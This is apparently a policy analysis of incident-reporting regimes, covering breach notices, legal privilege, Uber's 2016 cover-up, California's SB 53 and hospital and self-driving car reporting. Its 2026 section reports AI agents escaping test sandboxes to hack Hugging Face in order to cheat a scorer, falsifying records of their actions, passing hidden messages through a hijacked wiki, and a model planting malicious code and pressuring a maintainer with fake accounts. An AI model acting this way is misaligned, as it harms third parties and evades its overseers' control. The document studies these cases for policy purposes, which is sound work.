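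Companies also controlled the tone of their letters. Thirty percent were reassuring about the consequences and 10 percent were alarming. Bisogni judged that 23 percent played the event down, either by making it seem minor or by reading so much like junk mail that people might throw them away. Reassurance was most common where the company was most plainly at fault, appearing in 45 percent of letters about accidental disclosures but only 18 percent of those about hacking. This difference may be justified, because a file emailed to the wrong customer is often less dangerous than one stolen by criminals.

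In *You 'Might' Be Affected*, Zou, Danino and colleagues (2019) studied 161 data breach notices from Maryland's public database, about half of the suitable ones from the first six months of 2018. Seventy percent used words such as "may" or "potentially" that obscured whether the reader's data had been exposed, while 14 percent stated plainly whether it had been. Forty percent said the company had no evidence that anyone had misused the data.

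A company's statement that it has no evidence of misuse can be accurate. System logs often can't show whether an intruder opened a particular file, and the company has few ways of knowing what a thief did later. But a company that keeps poor logs will also have no evidence of misuse, and it can make the same statement as one that searched thoroughly and found nothing.

The Maryland notices also give some idea of how much a legal requirement achieves. State law required companies to list the types of data exposed, and 94 percent did. It did not require the date of the breach or of its discovery, and each date was missing from about 35 percent of notices. The law did not require a cause either, yet 93 percent gave one, sometimes as vague as "unauthorized access". Companies were still volunteering causes in 2018, but by 2026 about three-quarters of the notices on the ITRC's list did not give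 the method of attack. Companies can stop volunteering details within a few years if they come to think it dangerous to share them.

### Legal privilege

American law lets a company withhold some material from people who sue it. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and work-product protection covers documents prepared because a lawsuit is likely. If a lawyer hires the investigators after a breach, the company can argue that their findings are part of the legal advice. Neither protection covers the underlying facts, but a plaintiff who can't get the investigators' report has a much harder time finding them.

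Courts do not always accept the argument. They ask who hired and supervised the investigators, how widely the company circulated the findings, and whether the report served a business purpose such as repairing the system. Many of the lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed had lost confidence in the protection after courts ordered the bank Capital One and the convenience store chain Rutter's to hand over investigators' reports.

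The lawyers' solution was often to avoid a written report. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half told them not to as standard practice. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases. One lawyer had obtained written reports in about three-quarters of cases before the Capital One ruling, but went without them in at least three-quarters of cases afterwards.

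Lawyers heavily edited the reports that investigators did write. A former investigator recalled arguing with them for two or three days over whether to say that a particular server was vulnerable. Lawyers especially wanted to remove recommendations. If a client adopted three of nine suggested repairs and then suffered another attack, a plaintiff could point to the other six. Recommendations also make a report look like business advice, which weakens the claim to privilege.

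These figures come from interviews with a small, non-random group of specialists, so they can't establish how common a practice is across the country. The lawyers also had some good reasons for caution, because an early written theory can mislead people and be hard to take back. In one case, a chief executive decided that attackers had got in through the IT director's computer, but timestamps later showed that the breach had begun before anyone compromised that machine.

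Even so, the practice loses the kind of information that incident reports are meant to collect. Investigators said that clients without a written report struggled to remember what had gone wrong, check whether they had fixed it, and persuade senior managers to pay for repairs. A company that never wrote down the cause has little to give an agency later, even if it wants to help.

Law firms still give this advice openly. Morrison Foerster's *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege*, which a legal journal republished in January 2026, tells companies to prioritize privilege from the start of an investigation, because regulators and plaintiffs may obtain documents that aren't privileged. An AI developer whose model has injured people would face the same kinds of lawsuits and could get the same legal advice.

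The habit may also affect documents that developers write before anything goes wrong. Courts rarely treat routine security assessments as privileged, and some lawyers told Schwarcz and colleagues that they tried to prevent or soften assessments that made a client look bad. Lawyers could do the same with the summaries of internal risk assessments that large AI developers must send to the states.

### Uber's hidden breach

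Uber's concealment of a 2016 data breach is the extreme case. That November, hackers told Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, that they had taken a large amount of the company's data. The data covered about 57 million passengers and drivers and included some 600,000 driver's licence numbers. The FTC was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and Sullivan had testified to the agency under oath ten days before the hackers contacted him.

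Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders who report security flaws. The hackers signed non-disclosure agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. The payment and the agreements made a reportable theft look like security research. The public learned of the theft a year later, after a new chief executive had taken over and the company had investigated again.

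In 2018 Uber agreed to pay $148 million to settle with all fifty states and the District of Columbia. A federal jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing of a serious crime and actively concealing it. In May 2023 a judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. Sullivan appealed, arguing among other things that the agreements had authorised the hackers' access after the fact. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals rejected that argument and upheld the convictions in March 2025.

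The case shows that the chance of discovery grows with time. Employees leave, and new managers have little reason to protect their predecessors' secrets. In the earlier example, a 5 percent chance of discovery would not persuade the developer to report. If the chance is 5 percent every year, the cumulative chance reaches 9.75 percent after two years, which makes reporting the cheaper choice, and 23 percent after five. But a manager who expects to leave before the incident is discovered may still choose not to report it.

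It is less clear how much Sullivan's prosecution would deter an AI developer. His conviction for obstruction depended on an open federal investigation, and the other charge depended on the hackers' crime. If a model causes harm through a malfunction, there may be no open investigation and no underlying crime. The penalties in the state AI laws are fines on the company, so an executive who only failed to file a report would face much less personal risk than Sullivan did.

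### Three agencies instead of one

If several states collect reports, concealment could become either more attractive or less. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, which would pay $2 million to report to one state, would pay $2.5 million to report to all three. If it stays silent and somebody finds out, it faces up to $3 million in fines for a first violation in each state, plus the same $20 million in damage.

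If each of the three states independently has a 5 percent chance of discovering the incident, there is about a 14 percent chance that at least one will. The expected cost of staying silent is then $3.3 million, and the developer reports. But if all three agencies rely on the same newspapers and whistleblowers, the chance stays at 5 percent and the expected cost is only $1.15 million, so the developer doesn't report. Extra recipients therefore help only to the extent that they look for incidents in different ways or places. New York's attorney general has a portal for AI workers, and if it attracted people who would not have contacted California, it would raise the chance of discovery for every state.

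The effect on the content of reports is harder to judge. A developer that files in New York within 72 hours and in California within 15 days may give two different accounts because it learned more in between. Its lawyers will worry that someone will present the difference as evidence of a false statement, and the easiest way to keep the reports consistent is to put very little in them.

Companies seem to write for the most demanding state rather than the least, at least in layout. Zou and colleagues found 106 Maryland notices with headings, and 94 percent of them used the wording and order that California prescribes, although Maryland had no such rule. Companies evidently preferred one template that would pass everywhere, but many of the same notices still hedged about who was affected.

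All three AI laws currently accept a short statement of what happened, so developers don't have to write a fuller account for any state. That would change if New York's office used its power to require developers to report causes. A developer could still send the short version to the other two agencies, but New York could pass the longer one on.

### Does confidentiality make companies candid?

This evidence may apply less well to AI, because companies send AI incident reports to an agency in confidence, not to customers who may sue, and so should have less reason to be vague. Under the decision rule, confidentiality reduces the harm to a company from reporting an incident but not the harm if an unreported incident is discovered, so reporting is worthwhile even when discovery is less likely.

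A confidential system can attract many reports. Companies in the Netherlands sent thousands of breach reports to an authority that kept them private, though that doesn't show that the reports explained much. In Bisogni's study, attorneys general often received the number of victims when consumers did not. That difference can't be attributed to secrecy, because the attorneys general published the letters they received and many state laws require companies to give officials that number.

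A cyber insurer has its own reasons to protect a company's secrets, because it pays for much of the response to an attack and often for the lawsuits that follow. Yet Schwarcz and colleagues found that insurers almost never received written findings from investigators. Many got a telephone call instead, and one broker described lawyers who showed insurers slides but would not let them take a photograph. Several lawyers thought that sharing a report with an insurer would probably not forfeit privilege, but they refused to share one because no court had settled the question. Some also feared that the insurer would use the information to deny a claim or raise premiums.

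A state agency has more power over a company than an insurer does, because the same state can fine the company. Courts also disagree about whether a company that gives privileged material to a regulator can still withhold it from private plaintiffs. Congress addressed this problem for cyberattacks in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, under which a company does not forfeit privilege by reporting an attack to the federal government. The three AI laws do exempt reports from public records requests. That exemption stops a journalist from getting a report from the agency, but it does not by itself stop a plaintiff from demanding the developer's own copy in court.

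Confidential safety schemes also have mixed records, which suggests that confidentiality alone is not enough to get problems reported. NASA's aviation system has done well, but people have another incentive to use it, because the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. NASA's railway scheme attracted few companies, and hospitals underreport even to systems that promise confidentiality.

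Asking for specific information may work better. Some lawyers who normally avoided written reports told Schwarcz and colleagues that they might request one for a client under close regulatory scrutiny. When HIPAA or European privacy law required a client to document its findings, one lawyer prepared a separate report and withheld the privileged one. The regulator still got an account of the findings, though the company's lawyers had written it carefully.

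## How the AI incidents of 2026 came to light

SB 53 had been in force for a little over six months when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. The public has since learned of several similar events, none of them through a state reporting law. The disclosures came from developers, a victim, outside researchers and a government testing body.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a widely used website for sharing AI models and data. In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but they found a way to get it. They carried out about 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, according to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing paper for legislators. They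 were looking for information that would help them pass the test.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on July 16, three days after it ended. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face knew an autonomous AI system was responsible but not which model. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on July 19. The company connected its models to the break-in the next day and said so publicly on July 21, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

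OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know how significant the May discovery was, and testing resumed within days. If SB 53 had covered such near misses and the team had recognised one on May 31, a report would have been due by June 15, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began.

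A reporting requirement would have done little to speed up disclosure of the break-in. If counted from July 20, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on August 4, two weeks after OpenAI made the incident public.

The facts came out in stages. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) named a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a more capable unreleased one. A week later the company added that its models had also used accounts on four other online services. By then Hugging Face had published a 23-page account of the attack, while OpenAI's update had seven bullet points, as Fortune (2026) noted. OpenAI did not describe the May activity until August. If New York's 72-hour deadline had applied, OpenAI would have had to file a report by July 23, before any of these additions, and the law would not have required it to amend that report.

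### Which words of the law excluded it

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told legislators on August 10 that the event did not meet the threshold. He did not specify which threshold, according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), but the law's definition of a critical safety incident suggests which one he meant.

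The event was a loss of control in the ordinary sense of the phrase, but it did not meet the legal definition because it injured nobody. John Lindsay, who represented OpenAI at the hearing, said the phrase has both technical and legal meanings and declined to classify the event before the investigation ended.

The event also resembled the law's description of a catastrophe, because a model carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but the harm was far below the threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The category for stolen model weights did not apply either, because nobody had taken OpenAI's weights.

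The remaining category, deception of the developer, is the only one that requires no harm. The law excludes tests designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstates the exclusion in saying that it expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The unauthorised messages in May also began during training, before this test started.

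OpenAI would have had better grounds for not reporting based on the category's other conditions. These require that the deception was meant to defeat OpenAI's own controls and that it materially increased catastrophic risk. Outside investigators found that some agents had falsified records of their own actions, but the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the test's automated scorer, and they seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. However, the scorer could be considered one of OpenAI's controls. OpenAI has also called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, which makes it harder to argue that the risk had not increased. So the deception category arguably covered the event, although neither Cal OES nor OpenAI has said that it did.

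The deception category gets little attention even in Sacramento. The Assembly's briefing paper summarised the reporting duty as covering death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and left out deception. At the hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, also focused on deaths, injuries and financial damage.

She also mentioned the law's computing threshold, which could have excluded the event regardless of harm. OpenAI describes the model that did most of the hacking as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but outsiders can't tell from that whether its training took more than 10^26 operations.

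### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how its agents had behaved. Three researchers spent six days on the company's premises. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

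The investigation also helped to explain the incident. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, and they worked together on ways to cheat instead. OpenAI's own account supports this explanation. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved before the incident, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. Other developers could use this finding to check their tests for impossible tasks and train models to stop when they meet one. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report any of this information.

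However, OpenAI restricted the inquiry to June 26 through July 13, which excluded the warnings in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own network. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, the inquiry also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's response. The researchers could therefore explain what the agents did but not why OpenAI failed to stop them. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that the work was good but contained little about OpenAI's organisational failures.

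OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The researchers wrote that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. One redaction they noted concerned how the main model was trained and used, which might be relevant to the cause.

The researchers also had more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught any.

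Despite these limits, the public knows far more about the cause of this incident than about that of a typical data breach. That depended on OpenAI's cooperation, and SB 53 does not require developers to give outsiders access.

### The other incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search 141,000 records of its own hacking tests. It found three cases in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations, and it published them on July 30. Kyla Guru, an Anthropic manager who spoke at the August hearing, said that an outside testing partner had left the internet connection open by mistake, although the models had been told they had no internet access. The organisations had names very similar to those of the invented targets in the test. Guru also said that one of the models was not a frontier model. If so, SB 53 would not have covered its actions, however much harm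 they caused.

Meta disclosed a similar case soon afterwards. In July, KQED had listed Meta among the developers that had revealed no such events, but warned that this did not mean none had occurred. By August 10, Snow named Meta alongside OpenAI and Anthropic.

Another OpenAI case took much longer to emerge. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to each other. They wrote roughly 18,000 posts in two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outside researchers found the posts, and Reuters linked them to OpenAI on September 4. The company confirmed the incident the next day. Reuters also found that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks. OpenAI's explanation, according to PYMNTS, was that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour.

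Another disclosure followed a test by a government body, the UK AI Security Institute. In July the institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". However, SB 53 counts only deception of the developer, so it would not cover the model's deception of the maintainer.

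OpenAI had also announced on July 20 that it had paused a different unreleased model after the model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

| Incident | When it happened | Who disclosed it first | Time until the public knew | State duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | July 9–13 | Hugging Face, July 16 | 3 days after it ended; 8 days until OpenAI identified its models | No, according to Cal OES |
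| OpenAI model escapes a test and posts to GitHub | By July 20 | OpenAI, July 20 | Unclear | Probably not |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | Before July 30 | Anthropic, July 30 | Unclear; found in a search of old records | No, according to Cal OES |
| Meta system enters an outside organisation's systems | Before August 10 | Meta, by August 10 | Unclear | No, according to Cal OES |
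| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | Spring, including May | Outside researchers and Reuters, early September | About four months | Probably not |
| Claude Mythos 5 submits malicious code during a UK test | July | UK AI Security Institute, by mid-September | Less than three months | Probably not |

The date for the UK case is approximate. GovAI's September 18 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* already mentions an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project and lists government evaluators among those who had made incidents public.

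Hugging Face disclosed quickly but could not identify the model. OpenAI could explain the cause but decided which questions outsiders could ask. The researchers who found the wiki posts revealed an incident that OpenAI had not disclosed, but only months later.

SB 53 requires only the developer to report incidents. Breach notification laws generally require the organisation that held the exposed data to notify people, and that organisation may be the first to know. In this case, Hugging Face knew of the attack several days before OpenAI did. Hugging Face could have reported the event to Cal OES as a member of the public, but the agency does not have to review such reports.

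Publicity also led to further discoveries. Guru told the hearing that published information about the OpenAI incident had enabled Anthropic to check its own records. A confidential report to Cal OES would probably not have had this effect, because SB 53's list of permitted recipients does not include rival developers. Developers do have a private arrangement for sharing information about threats and dangerous capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how that arrangement works or how much companies use it.

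### What OpenAI told the European Union

OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face break-in, according to GovAI, although California did not require a report. The most likely legal basis is Article 55 of the EU's AI Act. As quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". OpenAI has also signed the EU's code of practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. If the five days ran from July 20, when OpenAI made the connection, the deadline was July 25.

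It is unclear whether OpenAI had to notify anyone. The Next Web points out that Article 55 applies once a company has put a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the model that did most of the hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, but Wijk and colleagues attribute only about 5 percent of the activity to it. OpenAI may have considered that share enough to require notification, or it may have notified the authorities as a precaution.

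The European Commission has also confirmed that OpenAI filed a report about the German wiki, but would not say when. A spokesman said these reports must be precise about the measures companies plan to take. SB 53 has no such requirement. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers, including for incomplete information, up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the European rules did not bring the wiki to light any sooner than California's did. Both sets of rules depend mainly on the developer to notice an incident and report it.

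### California's response

A Cal OES spokesperson defended SB 53 to Mission Local by saying it was never meant to make every security incident at an AI company reportable. This is a fair point about ordinary break-ins, since a small office has no reason to collect reports of them. It is a weaker defence here because OpenAI itself called the attack unprecedented.

Governor Gavin Newsom's office replied to critics that the law, SB 53, was designed to be updated as threats change. The law was also only months old. But the yearly review it requires covers matters such as the definition of a frontier model, so the review would not necessarily lower the threshold for harm.

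The state may also know more than it can make public. At the hearing, Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether Cal OES had received any reports through its online portal. Snow answered that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on sharing information, and that the OpenAI event had not met the threshold. His answer leaves open whether any company has filed a report about something else. OpenAI's confidential summaries of internal risks could also describe the break-in.

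Bauer-Kahan said that no company had met SB 53's thresholds when it passed, and that it was still unclear whether anyone was following the law. Outsiders can hardly check compliance without seeing the reports or a register of covered developers. Snow told the hearing that Cal OES had briefed developers on their reporting obligations after the summer's incidents and was still establishing procedures for handling serious reports. Bauer-Kahan thought the companies' voluntary disclosures would probably be more useful to the state than anything it received under the law.

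Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack. It could go further than the METR and Redwood inquiry, because an attorney general can demand documents and does not need the company's consent to ask what its managers knew in May. The findings may stay confidential unless the case leads to a lawsuit or settlement.

On August 21 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This wording would cover the attack on Hugging Face and probably Anthropic's three cases. It might not cover the German wiki incident, where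 the agents wrote thousands of posts but apparently stole nothing, or the warnings in May, when the agents were misusing OpenAI's own systems.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047, an earlier bill of his that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits, which might have revealed the problems in OpenAI's testing before July, but only if the auditors had looked at internal tests.

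The gap in SB 53 remained on September 18, when GovAI recommended extending reporting rules to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

### What a few cases can show

One serious incident is enough to show that a law has a gap. The attack on Hugging Face harmed an outside company, and the agency in charge concluded that the developer had no duty to report it.

Each case became public because a victim noticed it, a company chose to disclose it or an outsider happened to find it, so the cases cannot show how often AI systems break into places they should not. The cluster of disclosures between July and September does not prove that such events had become more common, either, because Anthropic found its three cases by looking for them.

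Anthropic's search is unusual in providing something like a denominator for an incident rate. If each record covers one test run, three cases in 141,000 records is a rate of one in 47,000. But the models could reach real organisations only in runs where somebody had left the internet connection open. If there were, say, 300 such runs, the rate would be one in 100. The one-in-47,000 rate also can't be applied to other companies, which have different models and tests.

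Some evidence suggests that the public cases are a small part of the total. In May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, METR published a study based on information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, it documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to cover their tracks. Many of these may have been minor, and the companies took part voluntarily, so the figure is not a reliable count either. But the study does show that developers had records of such behaviour well before the summer.

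### The first report from Cal OES

Cal OES must send the legislature its first annual report on critical safety incidents by January 1, 2027. California's register of agency reports did not yet list it as of August 7, 2026.

The report will cover incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. It may not include the attack on Hugging Face unless the office changes its view of the law or a company reports the attack anyway. It could well contain no incidents, even though AI models first publicly broke into other companies' systems on their own in 2026.

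A zero could mean that no event met the definition, that developers believed their models were below the computing threshold, or that somebody failed to report. Cal OES could make the figure easier to interpret by also publishing how many developers had sent it the required summaries of internal risks. If five had sent summaries and none had reported an incident, readers would at least know that five companies considered themselves covered. Readers could infer very little about safety from a zero if no developer had sent a summary.

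## Other safety data collected state by state

States collected safety reports long before they passed laws on data breaches or AI. Some of these older efforts help show which problems come from splitting collection among states and which come from badly designed rules. State counts of harm to hospital patients are nearly useless as national statistics, but state records of road deaths are among the best safety data in the country. Reports on self-driving cars fall in between.

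### Hospital harm

An adverse event is harm that medical care causes a patient, such as an infection from contaminated equipment. No national system collects reports of all such events, so states set up their own. *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2008), a survey by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found 26 state systems operating in January 2008, counting the District of Columbia as a state. Twenty-three used their own lists of reportable events.

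Under these lists, the same accident could require a report in one state but not in another. Suppose an infusion pump malfunctioned and a patient lost the use of a hand for ten days. New Jersey would have required a report because the loss lasted more than seven days, and New York probably would have because the injury was serious. Georgia would not have, because the patient survived. If the pump had seriously injured a nurse instead, only New York would have required a report.

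Eighteen states could supply a full year's count of events for 2006, and the counts ranged from 6 to 16,442. HHS OIG concluded that the data were unsuitable for measuring national incidence or trends.

The reports were still useful locally. Pennsylvania, the only state that collected reports of near misses, received one about a patient who nearly died because staff thought the colour of a wristband meant "do not resuscitate". That single report was enough for the state to warn hospitals about colour-coded wristbands, and the warning would have worked without naming the hospital. Many states also required more explanation than the AI laws do. Seventeen required the results of the hospital's analysis of what went wrong, and 20 required a plan to prevent a repeat.

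To find out how much the state systems missed, the inspector general had doctors review the medical records of 780 Medicare patients, a nationally representative sample of those in hospital in October 2008. The doctors found 293 harmful events, and investigators then checked which ones the hospitals had reported to a state. The table uses the national estimates from HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting* (2012). The estimates add up to 101 because of rounding.

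| What happened to every 100 harmful events | Number |
|---|---|
| The state had no reporting system | 40 |
| The state had a system but did not require a report | 49 |
| The state required a report and the hospital did not send one | 11 |
| The hospital reported the event | 1 |

Of the 99 unreported events, 40 occurred in states without a reporting system. If those states had copied the existing systems, and their hospitals had reported events at the same rate, the reported share would have risen only from 1 percent to less than 2 percent. Full compliance with the existing rules would have raised it to 12 percent.

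Pennsylvania required reports of harm of any severity, and its hospitals reported about one in seven of the events in the sample. Hospitals in the other states reported none of the events their states' rules covered. Pennsylvania's figure is very rough because it rests on only three reports, but the state's broad rule seems to have helped more than adding another state with a narrow rule would have.

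Of the 32 events that state rules covered but hospitals did not report, 31 were also missing from the hospital's own incident system, so hospitals had not deliberately hidden most of them. Six of the 32 had contributed to a patient's death. In other cases staff had used life-sustaining treatment, so they knew something was wrong but did not think of it as an event to record. OpenAI overlooked the significance of its early warnings in May 2026 in much the same way.

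Hospitals appear to have since become better at noticing harm. The inspector general repeated the study with 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018 and asked hospitals about the harm that reviewers found. Hospitals answered for 266 events. They had captured 94 (35 percent) in an incident system or another form of surveillance and missed 49 percent, and the rest were unclear. The earlier study, which looked only at incident systems, found that hospitals had captured 14 percent. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of the gaps to narrow definitions of harm. Staff did not consider the event to be harm in 46 percent of the missed cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, and hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones.

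The newer study, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), suggests that hospitals also fail to report events they have noticed. State rules covered eight of the 94 captured events, and hospitals reported one of the eight. Two of the other seven had contributed to deaths. The number reported may be slightly higher, because investigators counted events as unreported when hospitals could not say whether they had sent a report.

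The same study allows a small comparison of state and federal rules. Medicare requires hospitals to report certain infections using one set of national definitions and can cut payments to those that don't. Hospitals reported four of the nine captured infections that these rules covered. That is better than one in eight, but the numbers are too small to show that federal rules work better. Uniform definitions also did not prevent mistakes. One hospital left out an infection because it believed the patient had arrived with it, but the reviewers found that the infection had developed more than three days after admission.

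### A common format that few people used

With the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, Congress tried to make reports of hospital harm comparable. The act created patient safety organisations, outside bodies to which hospitals can report harm in confidence, and protected the reports from use in most lawsuits. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a federal research agency, wrote standard definitions and data fields called the Common Formats. Organisations that collect data in these formats can send the data to a national database.

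The database held 3,766,017 events at the end of 2025, according to AHRQ's *Generic Dashboard*. The agency warns, however, that the reports are not a representative sample and cannot be used to calculate how often harm occurs. AHRQ did not publish the first dashboards until June 2019, and they drew on about 15 percent of the listed organisations, according to its *NPSD Dashboards* (2019).

Hospitals choose whether to work with an organisation, and the organisation chooses whether to use the formats and pass any data on. Between 3 and 13 organisations contributed to the database each year from 2010 to 2022, according to HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025). The database received 200,110 reports in 2022, while one organisation told investigators that it alone collects 500,000 a year.

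Many organisations also changed the formats. About half of those working with hospitals used some version of the formats in 2023. Of five that the investigators interviewed, four had modified the formats and the fifth did not use them, so data from the five might not be comparable.

Two reasons for the low participation matter for AI. Organisations receive no federal money for this work, and converting their records is expensive, so they have little reason to do it. Hospitals also distrust the legal protection, which courts in different states have interpreted differently. Some hospitals fear that the health department will punish them for what they disclose, although the department can't see reports that identify them. AI developers could have the same fear about a state that both collects their reports and fines them.

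The programme has helped some hospitals and health systems improve. But it was national from the start, so state legislatures aren't to blame for its failure to produce national statistics. The state systems might have become more alike if they had adopted the formats, as HHS OIG suggested in 2008, but they didn't have to.

### Self-driving cars

In 2014, California began requiring companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements, which occur when the technology fails and switches off or when the safety driver has to take control for safety reasons. The companies also reported how far they had driven. In 2019, Waymo averaged 13,219 miles per disengagement and Cruise averaged 12,221, according to Claims Journal (2020).

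These figures are not fully comparable, even though they come from one state, under one rule, with mileage as a denominator. Companies had considerable freedom to decide which events counted, as Insurance Journal's *Why Safety Numbers on Driverless Cars Don’t Add Up* (2018) pointed out. Nissan left out cases in which a driver took over to start or finish a trip, while the chipmaker Nvidia counted them, according to Jalopnik's *California's Autonomous Car Reports Are The Best In The Country*.

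What a company counts as a disengagement can greatly change the rate it reports. In a hypothetical example, two companies' cars perform identically, with each fleet driving 10,000 miles over 100 trips and having two emergency takeovers. The first company counts only those takeovers and reports 5,000 miles per disengagement. The second also counts the handover at the end of every trip, for a total of 102 disengagements, and reports about 98 miles per disengagement.

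The measure also penalised caution. A company could improve its figure by telling safety drivers to wait longer before taking over, or by testing on easier roads. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports also excluded simulations, testing in other states and cars running under a deployment permit, which companies need for commercial service. The disengagement record therefore didn't include Waymo's paid rides.

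The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) chose an event that is easier to recognise when it ordered companies in 2021 to report crashes involving automated or assisted driving. A crash can involve another driver and leave a damaged car and perhaps a police report, so a company that hides one risks exposure. The company may still control the details. In October 2023 a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit the pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged them 20 feet. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) recounts that California revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused a video of the crash before the part that showed the dragging.

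NHTSA amended the order effective June 16, 2025. NHTSA explains that companies now report the most severe crashes within five days and lesser ones monthly, and that several companies no longer have to report the same crash unless they have different information about it. Monthly reports of lesser crashes by fully automated cars now cover only those likely to have caused more than $1,000 in property damage, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Some minor crashes are therefore no longer recorded, so a fall in crash counts after June 2025 would not by itself mean that the cars had become safer.

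Companies also no longer have to file a report for a month with no crashes. This saves paperwork, but those reports helped distinguish a company with nothing to report from one that had failed to report. The AI laws have never required reports for periods without incidents.

The federal order does not require companies to report their mileage. By June 2026 companies had reported 1,352 crashes in California and 237 in Texas, according to the California State Assembly. Without mileage, these counts can't show where the cars are safer. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, which allowed the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, to analyse its record. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that other companies don't publish theirs, so researchers can't compare the companies. Comparisons with human drivers are difficult even with mileage,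 partly because people often don't report minor collisions.

California has now gone further than the federal government. It adopted new rules on April 28, 2026, and is phasing some of them in. The rules end disengagement reports and require companies to report total miles, including those driven in commercial service. Companies must also report crashes in the federal format under every type of permit, even if the federal order lapses. Researchers will therefore have crash rates for each company in California, but not in Arizona or Texas.

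The new rules replace some of the old discretion with measurements, so two companies with the same sensor readings should make the same decision about whether to report. During testing, companies must report braking that cuts a car's speed by at least 3 metres per second, at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more.

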